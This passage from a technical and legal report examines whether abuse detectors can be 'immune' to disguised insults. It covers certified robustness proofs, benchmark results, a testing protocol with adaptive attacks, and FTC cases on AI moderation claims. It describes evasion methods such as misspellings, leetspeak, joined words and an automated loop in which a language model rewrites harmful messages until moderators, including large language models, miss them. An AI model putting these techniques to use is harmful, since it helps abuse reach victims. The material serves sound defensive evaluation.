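The attack leaves the remaining copies unchanged, so their votes stay the same. Even if all the affected votes switch, the share of votes for flagging the message falls by at most Δ. For a 20-word message with two words visible in each copy and two words changed by the attack, Δ = 1 − 153/190 = 0.195. If more than 69.5% of the original votes were for flagging, flagging keeps its majority.

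Showing fewer words makes Δ smaller but also gives the network less information. If the 20-word message contains a single insult, only 10% of the two-word copies include it. To reach 69.5%, the network would have to flag many copies that contain only ordinary words, so it would also flag harmless messages.

A better network can't solve this problem, because the certificate covers every possible replacement, not just synonyms. If "You are an idiot" had a certificate for one changed word, the detector would also have to flag "You are an angel". Whenever changing one word can make an abusive message harmless, a detector that classifies both correctly can't have this kind of certificate.

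Zeng and colleagues' results fit this argument. Their news stories contain many clues to the topic. With 90% of the words hidden, the classifier still identified the topic 91.1% of the time, and at least half of the stories had certificates for five or more changed words. On sentences from film reviews, where the verdict may depend on one word such as "love", hiding 90% of the words reduced accuracy to 49.6%, about the same as guessing. Hiding 30% kept accuracy at 92.4%, but the median certificate covered only one word. TextFooler, which can change more than one word, succeeded against that version in 86% of attempts. Short insults are probably more like the film reviews than the news stories.

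The published medians also rest on a looser formula than the one above. An attack can only take away votes that were already correct, so Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by β, the share of correct votes among the affected copies. This is valid if β is right for the words the attacker changes, but they approximate β by the share of correct votes among all copies. An attacker will choose the most informative words, which probably produce more correct votes than average. In the 20-word example, the approximation lowers the required share from 69.5% to 62.1%, so a certificate for a text whose share falls between the two is an estimate, not a proof.

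Even with the strict formula, the guarantee is statistical, because a long text has too many possible copies to classify them all. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 random copies to certify each text with 95% confidence. A platform would also have to classify many copies of every message to reach a decision.

### Inserted and deleted words

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) points out that a certificate for replaced words no longer holds if the attacker inserts a single word. Adding "absolute" to "You are an idiot" would be enough. The paper's method deletes random words instead of masking them, and its certificates cover any mix of inserted, deleted and replaced words up to a certain number.

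With two possible labels and a deletion rate of p, the winning label must get at least 1.5 − p^r of the votes for a certificate covering r edits. At a deletion rate of 90%, that means 69% of the votes for two edits and 97% for six. Seven edits would require more than 100%, so no text of any length can have a certificate for more than six edits at that rate.

The table shows the results with the best of three deletion rates for each dataset.

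| Texts | Average words | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Median edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News stories | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Emails, some of them spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| News, some of it unreliable (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| News, some of it satirical (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

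The defence reduces accuracy only slightly on most of these texts, but six edits is few for an email of 228 words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, which increased the average number of covered edits by more than 50%. Short texts keep the old minimum deletion rate, so chat messages would gain little.

*AdaptDel* also reports that the median number of covered versions rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Such numbers are less impressive than they sound, because an inserted word can be any word in the vocabulary. In the 2024 tests, six edits to an email allowed more than 10^38 versions. But removing all the spaces from a 20-word message takes 20 edits under this definition (one replacement and 19 deletions) and often leaves it readable.

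### Published certified accuracies

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that a classifier both labels correctly and has a certificate for. The papers allow such different changes to the text that their certified accuracies can't be ranked against each other.

| Source | Texts | Changes covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | IMDB film reviews | Every word, up to 8 listed substitutes each | 74.2% |
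| Jia and colleagues | Pairs of sentences (SNLI) | The same, in one of the two sentences | 72.7% |
| Huang, Stanforth and colleagues | Film review sentences | 3 neighbouring-key typos | 73.1% |
| Huang, Stanforth and colleagues | AG News stories | 2 neighbouring-key typos | 87.1% |
| *Causal Intervention* | IMDB film reviews | Word substitutions | 76.5% |
| *Causal Intervention* | Yelp business reviews | Word substitutions | 90.6% |

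Widening the set of changes can greatly reduce certified accuracy. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) also used AG News, but let the attacker insert, delete or replace any character. Certified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two, compared with the 87.1% for two neighbouring-key typos. The classifiers differ, but the wider choice of edits probably explains much of the gap. This wider set is also closer to what a bully can do, since "idiiot" requires an insertion.

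A paper may report high certified accuracy without stating how many changes the certificates cover. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 90.2% across news stories, product reviews and film reviews for synonym swaps, reordering, insertions and deletions. That figure averages the best result in each setting, and certified accuracy falls as the changes get larger until it drops abruptly to zero. *Text-CRS* measures the size of an insertion by distances between embeddings, so a certificate may cover some inserted words and not others. *CERT-ED* concludes that for texts of more than two words, these certificates don't guarantee resistance to even one arbitrary word edit.

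Newer methods face the same trade-off. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts random masking to large language models and fills the gaps with words of similar meaning. This should preserve more of the message, but the proof then depends on the choice of similar words. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tests a classifier that reads text and images together. Randomly replacing a quarter of the words reduced its accuracy from 100% to 32%, and replacing half reduced it to 4%. The paper therefore certifies only words that an attacker adds at the end, where accuracy stayed at 89% even at the higher replacement rate. Such a certificate could cover an insult followed by "love, friend", but not a misspelling of the insult.

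None of the figures in the two tables above comes from toxic comments, hate speech or cyberbullying. Spam is the closest match, since spammers also try to evade filters, but emails are long and usually contain more than one sign of spam.

Certified accuracy could also be misleading on abuse data. A detector that never flags anything makes the same decision however a message is changed, so it has a valid certificate for every harmless message. On the Formspring posts used to test Samurai, this detector's certified accuracy would be 93%. A vendor would need to report certified recall, the share of abusive messages that the detector both flags and has a certificate for.

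### What a certificate leaves out

Zeng and colleagues object that defenders who certify a classifier against a list of synonyms must assume that attackers use the same list. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight substitutes per word, while TextFooler selects from 50 and a person can think of others. New slang and private nicknames are a particular problem because developers can't list an insult that nobody has used yet.

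Methods that allow any replacement word don't need a list, but they limit the number of changes, and a paraphrase easily exceeds that limit. "You are an idiot" and "There's nothing between your ears" have no words in common, so turning one into the other means changing the whole message. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues explicitly exclude paraphrases from their proofs, and *AdaptDel* acknowledges that counting edits is only a substitute for measuring whether the meaning has stayed the same.

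A certificate also doesn't show that the original decision was right. The toy classifier misses "You are a moron". If all the listed substitutes for "moron" also have a weight of 0, no allowed change can raise the score, so a valid certificate would guarantee that the classifier still misses the insult under those changes.

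## How a claim of immunity could be tested

A vendor that claims its detector resists attacks needs tests to support the claim if it has no mathematical proof. Broader claims need more testing.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Resists these listed attacks | Results for every attack on the list, on messages the developers haven't used | A listed attack that succeeds more often than the vendor states |
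| Resists attackers with these powers | Results from skilled people who know the defence and use every power the claim allows | An attacker who stays within those powers and succeeds more often than the vendor states |
| Immune | A proof that covers every abusive text | A single success |

A claim that a detector "resists" attacks also needs a number, such as "at most 5% of attacked messages get past the detector". Without one, the vendor can describe almost any result as resistance.

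### Fixing the terms

The tester first has to know what counts as an attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend stating a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For a chat filter, the attacker's goal might be to get an insult to the victim without the filter flagging it. The attacker might be allowed to change two letters per word, try each message ten times, and see only whether the message appears in the chat.

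The number of tries an attacker gets greatly affects the result. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), a paper on defending text classifiers, points out that the field had no established protocol for these tests and that a defence looks stronger when the attacker gets fewer tries. Its own tests set no limit. A vendor whose product blocks users after ten failures can reasonably test with ten tries, but should also report results for one, 100 and 1,000, because a bully can open a new account and keep trying.

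The attackers in a test should also know how the product works. Carlini and colleagues take this rule from cryptography, where a system may depend on a secret key but not on a secret design, because a leaked key is easier to replace. Samurai's design is already public because the company patented it.

The vendor then has to commit to one version of the detector and one threshold. When Becker and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation model, they named a dated snapshot, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, so readers know which model the results describe. For Perspective, they couldn't tell whether the model had changed since the study they were repeating. That study hadn't stated its thresholds, so they contacted the original researchers and worked the thresholds out from the published scores. Two detectors' F1 scores dropped sharply outside a narrow range of thresholds, though for some others the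 exact threshold hardly mattered.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers are poorly placed to test their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines thirteen defences, mostly for image classifiers, that leading machine learning conferences had accepted. Nearly all the developers had tried attacks adapted to their defence, yet the paper's attacks got past all thirteen using well-known techniques, and were simpler than the developers' own. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The paper concludes that this work cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis.

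A program can still do part of it. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, built an automated test for content moderation from 5,002 messages that had evaded moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them. They grouped the messages into 229 clusters with similar meanings and disguises, then attacked each cluster in rounds:

1. A language model rewrites the messages according to a written strategy.
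2. The moderator under test decides whether to flag each rewrite, and the attacking model scores how recognisable the harmful meaning still is.
3. The attacking model studies the failures and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores better.

The moderators included seven leading language models. After twelve rounds, an average of 80.3% of the rewrites got past them with the harmful meaning still recognisable. For abusive messages the average was 62.5%, ranging from 46.8% for GPT-5.5 to 78.6% for GLM 5.1. Success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. Jian and colleagues also trained three small models on real moderation data, but this training changed the attack's success rate by at most about three percentage points.

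These rates aren't comparable with most others in the research on attacks, because most studies start with messages that the detector catches, while the original messages here had already evaded a platform's moderation. The test also includes no harmless messages, so a moderator that flagged everything would get a perfect result. The attack's strength depends on the language model it uses, so a vendor could get a better result by choosing a weaker attacker. But the test shows how much a detector's apparent resistance can depend on whether the attacker gets feedback.

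Testers should use several different attacks and, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends, score each item by the attack that works best on it. Suppose misspellings get 30 of 100 insults past a detector and synonyms get 30 others past it. Each attack succeeds on 30% of the insults, but a bully who can choose between them for each insult succeeds on 60%.

The test should include attacks that the product's developers didn't use in training. Carlini and colleagues also suggest ways to catch a faulty test. An attack's success rate should rise as the attacker gets more freedom, and should eventually reach 100%. If it doesn't, the attack is probably broken. If doubling the length of the search still produces more successes, the testers stopped too early.

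### What a clean result proves

Suppose that every attack in a test fails. If each try has a probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is

(1 − p)^n

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 300 independent attacks all fail is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher success rate would make 300 failures even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1%. When all n attacks fail, this bound is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures and no successes.

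The bound applies only to the kind of trial that was run. If 300 random misspellings fail to evade detection, that is no evidence about synonyms or carefully chosen misspellings. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker doesn't search at random. The trials also have to differ from each other, because 300 spellings of "idiot" mostly test how the product handles one word.

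Even when an attack has a low success rate per try, repeated tries make at least one success more likely. At 5% per try, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. At 1% per try, a rate that 300 test tries with no successes can't rule out, the chance is about 63% over 100 tries.

The independence assumption fails when attackers learn from their tries. Suppose a bully knows twenty ways to disguise an insult, and one of them works. Picking one at random for each of ten tries, with repeats allowed, gives the 40% chance above. Ruling out each disguise that fails raises the chance to 50%, because the ten tries then cover half of the twenty. If the detector shows its scores, the bully can also see which disguises came close and improve them. Once the bully finds the one that works, reusing it in the next message raises the chance of success on a single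 try from 5% to close to 100%.

The calculation can also overstate the risk. If 5% of messages are easy to disguise and the rest are impossible to disguise, an attacker who makes ten tries per message will still succeed with only 5% of messages, the same as with one try.

Testers can avoid much of this problem by counting a whole attack as one trial, for example one person with one message and ten tries. If 300 such attacks fail, the 1% bound applies to the whole attack, however the person used the ten tries. But if one person carries out all 300, the trials still aren't independent, because that person may lack the right idea. A vendor therefore needs many testers as well as many messages. If 30 testers all fail, the upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed is still about 10%.

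### Readers and false alarms

The people who judge whether an altered text is still abusive should not see the original or know whether the detector flagged the altered version. If they decide that a text the detector missed is no longer abusive, the attacker should be allowed to keep trying, as a bully would. If 60 of 300 failed attacks used harmless texts, only 240 count as evidence, and the upper bound on the attack success rate rises to 1.25%.

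A language model can do some of this checking, but people need to check the model. Jian and colleagues compared their model's judgements with human ones on a sample of rewrites that had evaded the detector. People agreed with the model on 83.8% of the rewrites it judged still harmful. The model more often made the opposite error, rejecting rewrites that people considered harmful, so the published success rates may be too low.

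The vendor should report recall and the false positive rate at the threshold used in the attack test, since a threshold that flags more messages would make the detector look harder to evade. Carlini and colleagues similarly ask for accuracy without an attack to be reported, because even a small loss of ordinary accuracy may not be worth it if attacks are rare and not very harmful. If the product holds doubtful messages for a moderator, the vendor should also report how many harmless ones it holds.

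The harmless texts should include misspelled ones, since a spelling corrector can turn an innocent typo into an insult. This part of the test needs a large sample. On a forum with 100,000 messages, of which 1% are abusive, a false positive rate of 1% means 990 false alarms, almost one for each abusive message. Testing 300 harmless messages without a false alarm can't rule out a 1% rate. It would take about 3,000 without a false alarm to lower the upper bound on the rate to 0.1%, or about 99 false alarms on the same forum.

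### Repeating the test after updates

A test result applies only to the version tested, and an update can change many decisions. When *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* rescored about 99,000 text fragments from 2020 with Perspective, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Only 232 fragments rose from below 0.5 to above it.

The same paper rescored a less than six-month-old public ranking of 37 language models. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and as a result 24 of the 37 moved to a different rank. Perspective's operators announced some updates in an online group but said they couldn't announce all of them.

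The paper recommends keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it regularly. A vendor could easily do this with a few thousand attacked and harmless messages. If the scores change, the vendor needs to repeat the whole test, including the search for new attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients* also recommends retesting any modified defence, because an attack adapted to the old version may miss weaknesses in the new one.

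### HateCheck as an outside test

HateCheck is a good model for testing a list of known attacks. Röttger and colleagues chose what to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They wrote 3,901 statements, and five people labelled each one. They dropped statements if too many labellers disagreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

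Five of HateCheck's 29 tests cover altered spelling. The table shows the share of hateful statements that each detector caught. Two of the detectors, Perspective and SiftNinja, are commercial products.

| Change | Example | Perspective | SiftNinja | BERT, first version | BERT, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped | "I haet [group]" | 88.7% | 11.3% | 69.9% | 58.6% |
| Letters missing | "[group] are a cancr" | 74.3% | 0.0% | 59.3% | 47.9% |
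| Space missing | "Deathto all [group]" | 80.1% | 13.5% | 68.1% | 51.1% |
| Spaces added | "I want to k i l l all [group]" | 74.0% | 22.5% | 43.9% | 37.6% |
| Leetspeak | "[group] lives aren't worth sh1t" | 68.2% | 16.2% | 48.0% | 43.9% |

Perspective caught about 76% of the 760 misspelled statements, compared with 89.5% of all hateful statements. SiftNinja caught about 13% of the misspelled statements and 9% of all the hateful ones. Its vendor could truthfully have said that misspellings didn't lower its detection rate, but only because the rate was already so low.

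These results would support a narrow claim, such as "in December 2020, Perspective's identity attack score, with a threshold of 0.5, caught 89% of HateCheck statements with swapped letters". They don't show how Perspective would do against someone who searches for a misspelling that evades it, because the statements were written in advance. Most of them also come from templates that differ only in the group they name, so the 133 statements with swapped letters provide less evidence than 133 unrelated ones would. Since the set has no harmless misspelled statements, a detector could pass all five spelling tests by flagging every statement with a misspelled word.

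Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on HateCheck shows only the absence of a particular weakness, and they call exaggerated claims based on such results a misuse of the test. A result in English also doesn't carry over to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and has separate spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, whose scripts allow different ways of disguising words.

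### An audit of five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services without the vendors' involvement. They ran the main tests in spring 2024 and repeated them that summer, with consistent results. The table shows the error rates on two of their four datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments by real people, and ToxiGen contains machine-written statements in which the hate is often only implied.

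| Service | Civil Comments: hateful missed | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

Google missed almost none of the hateful comments on Civil Comments, but it flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The 33.2% miss rate reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen is doubtful, because its reported accuracy of 70.3% implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful statements. With either figure, every service missed more than 30% of them, and Perspective missed three quarters. Nobody had disguised these texts to beat a particular service, so the claim of immunity would already fail for all five.

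The researchers also examined about 1,100 of the missed texts by hand and attributed at most 3% of each service's misses to unusual spelling. That share depends on how many of the texts were misspelled in the first place, and the datasets weren't collections of disguised insults, so the low figure isn't evidence that the services resist misspellings. If only 2% of the texts have unusual spelling, a detector can miss all of them and still make most of its errors for other reasons.

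Such audits take time and money. Explaining the errors of Perspective and Microsoft's service alone required two weeks of continuous requests, and three of the five services charge for access. A vendor that wants independent evidence could give outside testers free access and a higher request limit.

### What vendors say and what they publish

Some vendors' wording is far more cautious than Samurai's. Hartmann and colleagues quote a disclaimer for Google's language service: "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." The disclaimer contains no guarantee about misspellings or anything else, so no test could refute it. Customers also have to find out for themselves how many harmless comments the service flags.

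OpenAI's guidance, also quoted in the audit, advises users to "try splitting long pieces of text into smaller chunks", each under 2,000 characters, for higher accuracy. This implies that the service is less accurate on long text. Splitting could help against an insult buried in friendly text, though OpenAI doesn't present it as a defence against evasion, and a test could easily check whether it helps. The guidance doesn't explain what to do when the service flags one chunk and not the next.

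Jigsaw, which has published more evidence than most, reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data and advises against fully automatic moderation. The audit found an AUC of 0.972 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had also released, but only 0.829 on ToxiGen and 0.739 on SBIC, a collection of posts that often imply stereotypes. The published figure was therefore accurate for familiar data and too high for other kinds, but none of these numbers measures resistance to deliberate evasion.

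Samurai's later claim that it "often" catches disguises comes closest to a testable claim about evasion, but the company would first need to define "often".

### Applying the protocol to Samurai

The 2018 report on Samurai meets one requirement of the protocol by giving precision and recall on ordinary posts. But it doesn't specify which changes an attacker may make or how many tries they get, and it includes no attack test.

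The same posts would make a good starting point for a proper test. Testers could alter the harmful posts that Samurai caught and try to get them past the system, using the patent to look for weak points. The harmless posts probably include enough typos for testers to measure false alarms on misspelled text. The testers would need to choose Samurai's settings before the test, without using the labels. If Samurai did well, its makers could replace "immunity" with a figure for how well it resists a stated kind of attacker.

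### Why full immunity is out of reach

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works, and no finite test can do that. A proof would need a precise definition of the allowed changes. "Any change that leaves a text people would still find abusive" is too vague, because that judgment depends on who reads the text and what they know.

A stronger argument is that the claim of immunity is false, not just impossible to prove. Suppose some pupils call a classmate "Shrek" to mock her appearance, while a film club uses "Hi Shrek!" as a friendly greeting. A detector that uses only the message text must treat both cases alike, so it either misses the bullying or flags the greeting. A detector that also uses the identities of the sender and recipient could tell the two cases apart. But the pupils could then agree on a new name at school,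 where the detector has no access to the conversation, and only a detector that flags every message would be sure to catch it.

A claim of immunity to a limited set of changes can still be checked by testing every change. A word like "idiot" has 285 possible one-letter changes, so testing them all for one such word in each of 200 insulting messages would take about 57,000 queries, or 16 hours at one per second. If the detector flags every variant that people still read as an insult, the claim is true for those messages and that version of the product, and no statistical inference is needed. Getting "There's nothing between your ears" past the detector would then reveal a weakness but wouldn't refute the claim, which covers only one-letter changes.

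A narrow test can expose a weak product, even though passing it doesn't prove that the product is strong. A critic can object that a claim this narrow is of little use, since bullies don't limit themselves to one letter. Carlini and colleagues concede a similar point about the small changes in most image research, but they argue that a system that can't withstand small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Vendors can make the limits more realistic by basing them on disguises that people have used, such as the 600,000 spellings that Le and colleagues collected, but they would have to keep adding new ones as people invent them.

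## What the law requires of claims about AI moderation

In the United States, a vendor needs evidence for any factual claim about a moderation tool before it makes the claim, though it doesn't have to publish a test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces this rule, has brought cases over claims about an anti-bullying filter, a face recognition system that supposedly "cannot be fooled", and the accuracy of a text classifier. All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided how much testing the claims needed.

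### A reasonable basis before the claim

US law prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) said that advertisers must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim about a product before they publish it. This is because such a claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, and buyers would rely on it less if they knew the advertiser had none.

An advertiser can break the law with a claim that turns out to be true. Suppose a vendor advertises that its filter catches 90% of disguised insults but has never measured this. If a test the following year finds that the filter catches 92%, the vendor still had no reasonable basis when it ran the advertisement. The FTC may consider the later test when deciding whether to sue or how strict an order should be, but it doesn't have to.

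The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have at least the tests it mentions. If an ad doesn't state how much evidence supports it, the FTC considers the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. For a bullying filter, the possible harm to children is a reason to require strong evidence, while the cost of hiring skilled attackers to test it is a reason to require less. A vendor can avoid that cost by making a narrower claim.

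Advertisers are also responsible for reasonable interpretations that they didn't intend. A parent who reads that a filter "stops bullying" could reasonably expect it to recognise "1diot" as well as "idiot", even if the vendor was thinking only of normally spelled words.

Companies need no evidence for puffery, which is vague praise that no buyer would take as fact. The FTC took a strict view of this exception in a blog post for businesses, writing that "AI-related claims aren't puffery." The post is guidance, not a court ruling, and a company could argue that "world class" is only praise. It would be much harder to argue this about "filters out bullying", because that phrase describes what the product does.

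### NGL Labs and the insults that got through

NGL Labs ran an app that let people collect anonymous messages by posting a link on Instagram or Snapchat. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), filed jointly with the Los Angeles district attorney, partly concerns how the company reassured parents. NGL told the public that the app was safe for children and teenagers because of its "world class AI content moderation". The company said this moderation combined deep learning with "rule-based character pattern-matching algorithms" to "filter out harmful language and bullying", and could also interpret emojis.

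According to the complaint, one media outlet tested the app and found that its filters let through "You're fat", "Everyone hates you", "You're a loser" and "You're ugly". Another reported that the app didn't block threatening messages with knife and dagger emojis. In early 2023, an assistant principal in New York told the company that students were using the app to send threats and sexually explicit messages. The FTC alleged that NGL had read several of the articles and received many such complaints, but kept making the claim.

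Nobody had disguised the insults that the filter missed, just as nobody had disguised "You are a moron" when the toy classifier failed to flag it, so the case provides no evidence about how the filter handled deliberate evasion. Four phrases also can't show what share of the bullying the filter caught, since it may have blocked many other messages. But these insults are so common that almost any test before launch would have included them.

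User complaints are a poor measure of the filter's performance, because some of the harassment apparently came from NGL itself. The FTC alleged that the company sent users millions of computer-generated messages that appeared to come from friends, such as "I know what you did". It then offered a subscription, at up to $9.99 a week, that would supposedly reveal the sender. One founder wrote to colleagues that many harassment complaints seemed to come from these fake messages.

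The FTC charged NGL with making a false claim about its moderation, not with lacking evidence for a claim that might have been true. Evidence that a claim is false can date from before or after the claim, so the case didn't test the rule that companies must have evidence before they make a claim. The agency's blog post still used the case to remind other companies of that rule.

### What the NGL order prohibits

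NGL and its two founders settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC announced that they would pay $5 million, with $4.5 million for consumers and a $500,000 civil penalty for the district attorney's office. The payment settled six counts, including some about subscription charges and children's data, so its size doesn't show how seriously the agency took the moderation claim. The settlement bans the defendants from offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18. Perkins Coie's *FTC Order Bans Anonymous Messaging App from Serving Minors* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes this as the first time the FTC had required a business to block minors from an online service.

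Two clauses of the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2024) deal with AI. One bars the defendants from misrepresenting that cyberbullying "will be completely or mostly filtered out" by content moderation or AI. The other bars them from misrepresenting "the capabilities of any artificial intelligence or machine learning technology". Both cover express and implied claims, apply to any product the defendants sell, and have no end date.

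The order prohibits false claims, so NGL could say that a filter removes most bullying if that were true. But the order doesn't define "most" or state whether the claim must hold when bullies try to evade the filter. Suppose a filter catches 70 of 100 bullying messages. If the bullies then disguise those 70 messages and 40% of them get through, the filter catches only 42. A vendor that had tested only plain messages would have evidence for its claim, but the claim would be false on a site where bullies disguise their messages.

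All five commissioners voted for the case, and two wrote separately. Holyoak strongly supported the settlement and noted the allegation that the app was "rife with cyberbullying despite NGL's claim to filter out such content" (*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). Ferguson, in a statement Holyoak joined, didn't discuss the moderation claim (*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2024). Neither objected to treating a false claim about AI moderation as deceptive. Both were concerned about a different count, which accused NGL of unfairly marketing an anonymous app to teenagers. They supported that count on the facts of this case but rejected the idea that marketing any such app to teenagers is illegal. Ferguson argued that a general ban would raise free speech problems and that anonymity can protect teenagers, and Holyoak gave the example of an app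 for asking about mental health treatment.

### IntelliVision and the system that "cannot be fooled"

The FTC case closest in wording to a claim of immunity is about face recognition, not text. IntelliVision sold software for products such as home security systems, which scan people's faces before letting them in. An obvious attack is to hold up a photo of the owner. The company claimed on its website that its technology "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image".

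The FTC's *Complaint* of December 2024 alleged that IntelliVision had some tests of this technology, but not enough to support an "unqualified claim". It charged that the claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked evidence for it when it made it. The complaint doesn't describe a photo or video that fooled the system. The second part of the charge didn't require one, because making an absolute claim without adequate tests is already a violation.

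IntelliVision advertised to manufacturers and other companies that built its software into their own products. Moderation vendors also sell mostly to businesses, so the case suggests that having professional customers wouldn't be a defense for them. A critic might use wording similar to the FTC's about the claim of "immunity" in the Samurai report, but that doesn't imply that Samurai's makers broke any law.

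In his concurring statement on IntelliVision, Ferguson supported this charge "without reservation" and called the claim "categorical". His main point was about another claim, that the software had "zero gender or racial bias". He argued that "bias" has several meanings, and that a company that doesn't specify one must have evidence for every reasonable interpretation. By the same reasoning, a vendor that advertises "resistance to adversarial attacks" without defining the attacks might need evidence that its detector resists synonyms and joined words as well as misspellings.

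### The testing that IntelliVision must do

The FTC's *Decision and Order* allows IntelliVision to make claims about detecting such tricks only if it has "competent and reliable testing" to support them when it makes them. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate and reliable. The company must also document the tests in detail. The table lists some of the required records, along with possible equivalents for a text detector, which are not part of the order.

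| Required record for face recognition | Possible equivalent for text |
|---|---|
| Source and number of images | Source and number of messages |
| Number of different people in the images | Number of different writers and insults |
| Techniques used to modify the images | Kinds of disguise, and who chose them |
| Whether the tests check that a live person is present | Whether the tests include deliberate evasion |
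| Demographic information, if collected | Languages, and groups that the messages mention |
| Anything that contradicts or qualifies the results | Every attack that succeeded |

The last row may be the most useful for buyers, because without it a vendor could run ten tests and advertise only the best one. IntelliVision must keep unfavourable results for five years after it last makes the claim, but the order doesn't require it to publish them.

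The order doesn't set a maximum error rate or require testers who know how the defence works, as a sound test of a text detector would. The FTC received no public comments on the proposed order and approved the final version 5–0. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) dates the order to January 8, 2025, and gives its term as 20 years. The order doesn't require any payment, but breaking it could lead to civil penalties.

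The comparison with text holds for the basic problem, since an attacker chooses the input in both cases. But the range of photos and videos is narrower than the range of messages a bully can write. Testers can also verify whether a live person is in front of the camera, while people may disagree about whether an altered message is still abusive.

Face recognition also had public tests, run by NIST. The FTC used the results to dispute IntelliVision's claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, since its software wasn't among the 100 best on one of the measures. Text classifiers have no established test of resistance to attack, so a vendor would find it harder to show that experts generally accept its method. The lack of a test doesn't excuse an absolute claim, but it makes it harder to predict what evidence the FTC would accept for a modest one.

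### Workado and the agency's policy since 2025

The FTC's next relevant case concerned a text classifier that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. Workado, which sold it, advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the official summary in the Federal Register (2025), the claim covered all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Independent tests on general text found an accuracy of 53%, barely better than guessing if people wrote half of the texts.

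Workado's case, like NGL's, was about ordinary accuracy, since nobody had altered the texts to fool the program. It also shows that evidence from one kind of text may not support a claim about all kinds. A moderation vendor would face the same problem if it tested its product on long news comments and advertised the result to a gaming platform, where messages are short and full of slang.

The FTC approved its final order against Workado by three votes to none on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not make claims about the effectiveness of its AI detectors without "competent and reliable evidence", and must keep that evidence and notify eligible customers of the settlement. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and will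 probably include information about how a model was trained and tested.

In December 2025 the FTC also set aside its 2024 settlement order with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate product reviews. The agency had accused Rytr of giving users the means to post fake reviews, not of exaggerating the tool's abilities, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the agency has become more tolerant of false advertising about AI.

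In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The proposal concerns what AI systems tell users more than what vendors claim about the systems. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) describes it as a fairly aggressive use of the agency's power over deception. TechFreedom (2026), a policy group, argues in its comments that the FTC has generally avoided conflict with free speech rights by keeping to commercial speech. A vendor's advertisement for a bullying filter is commercial speech, so that objection wouldn't protect a false claim in it.

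### Duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires many platforms to publish a report at least once a year that includes "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools. Small companies are generally exempt. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

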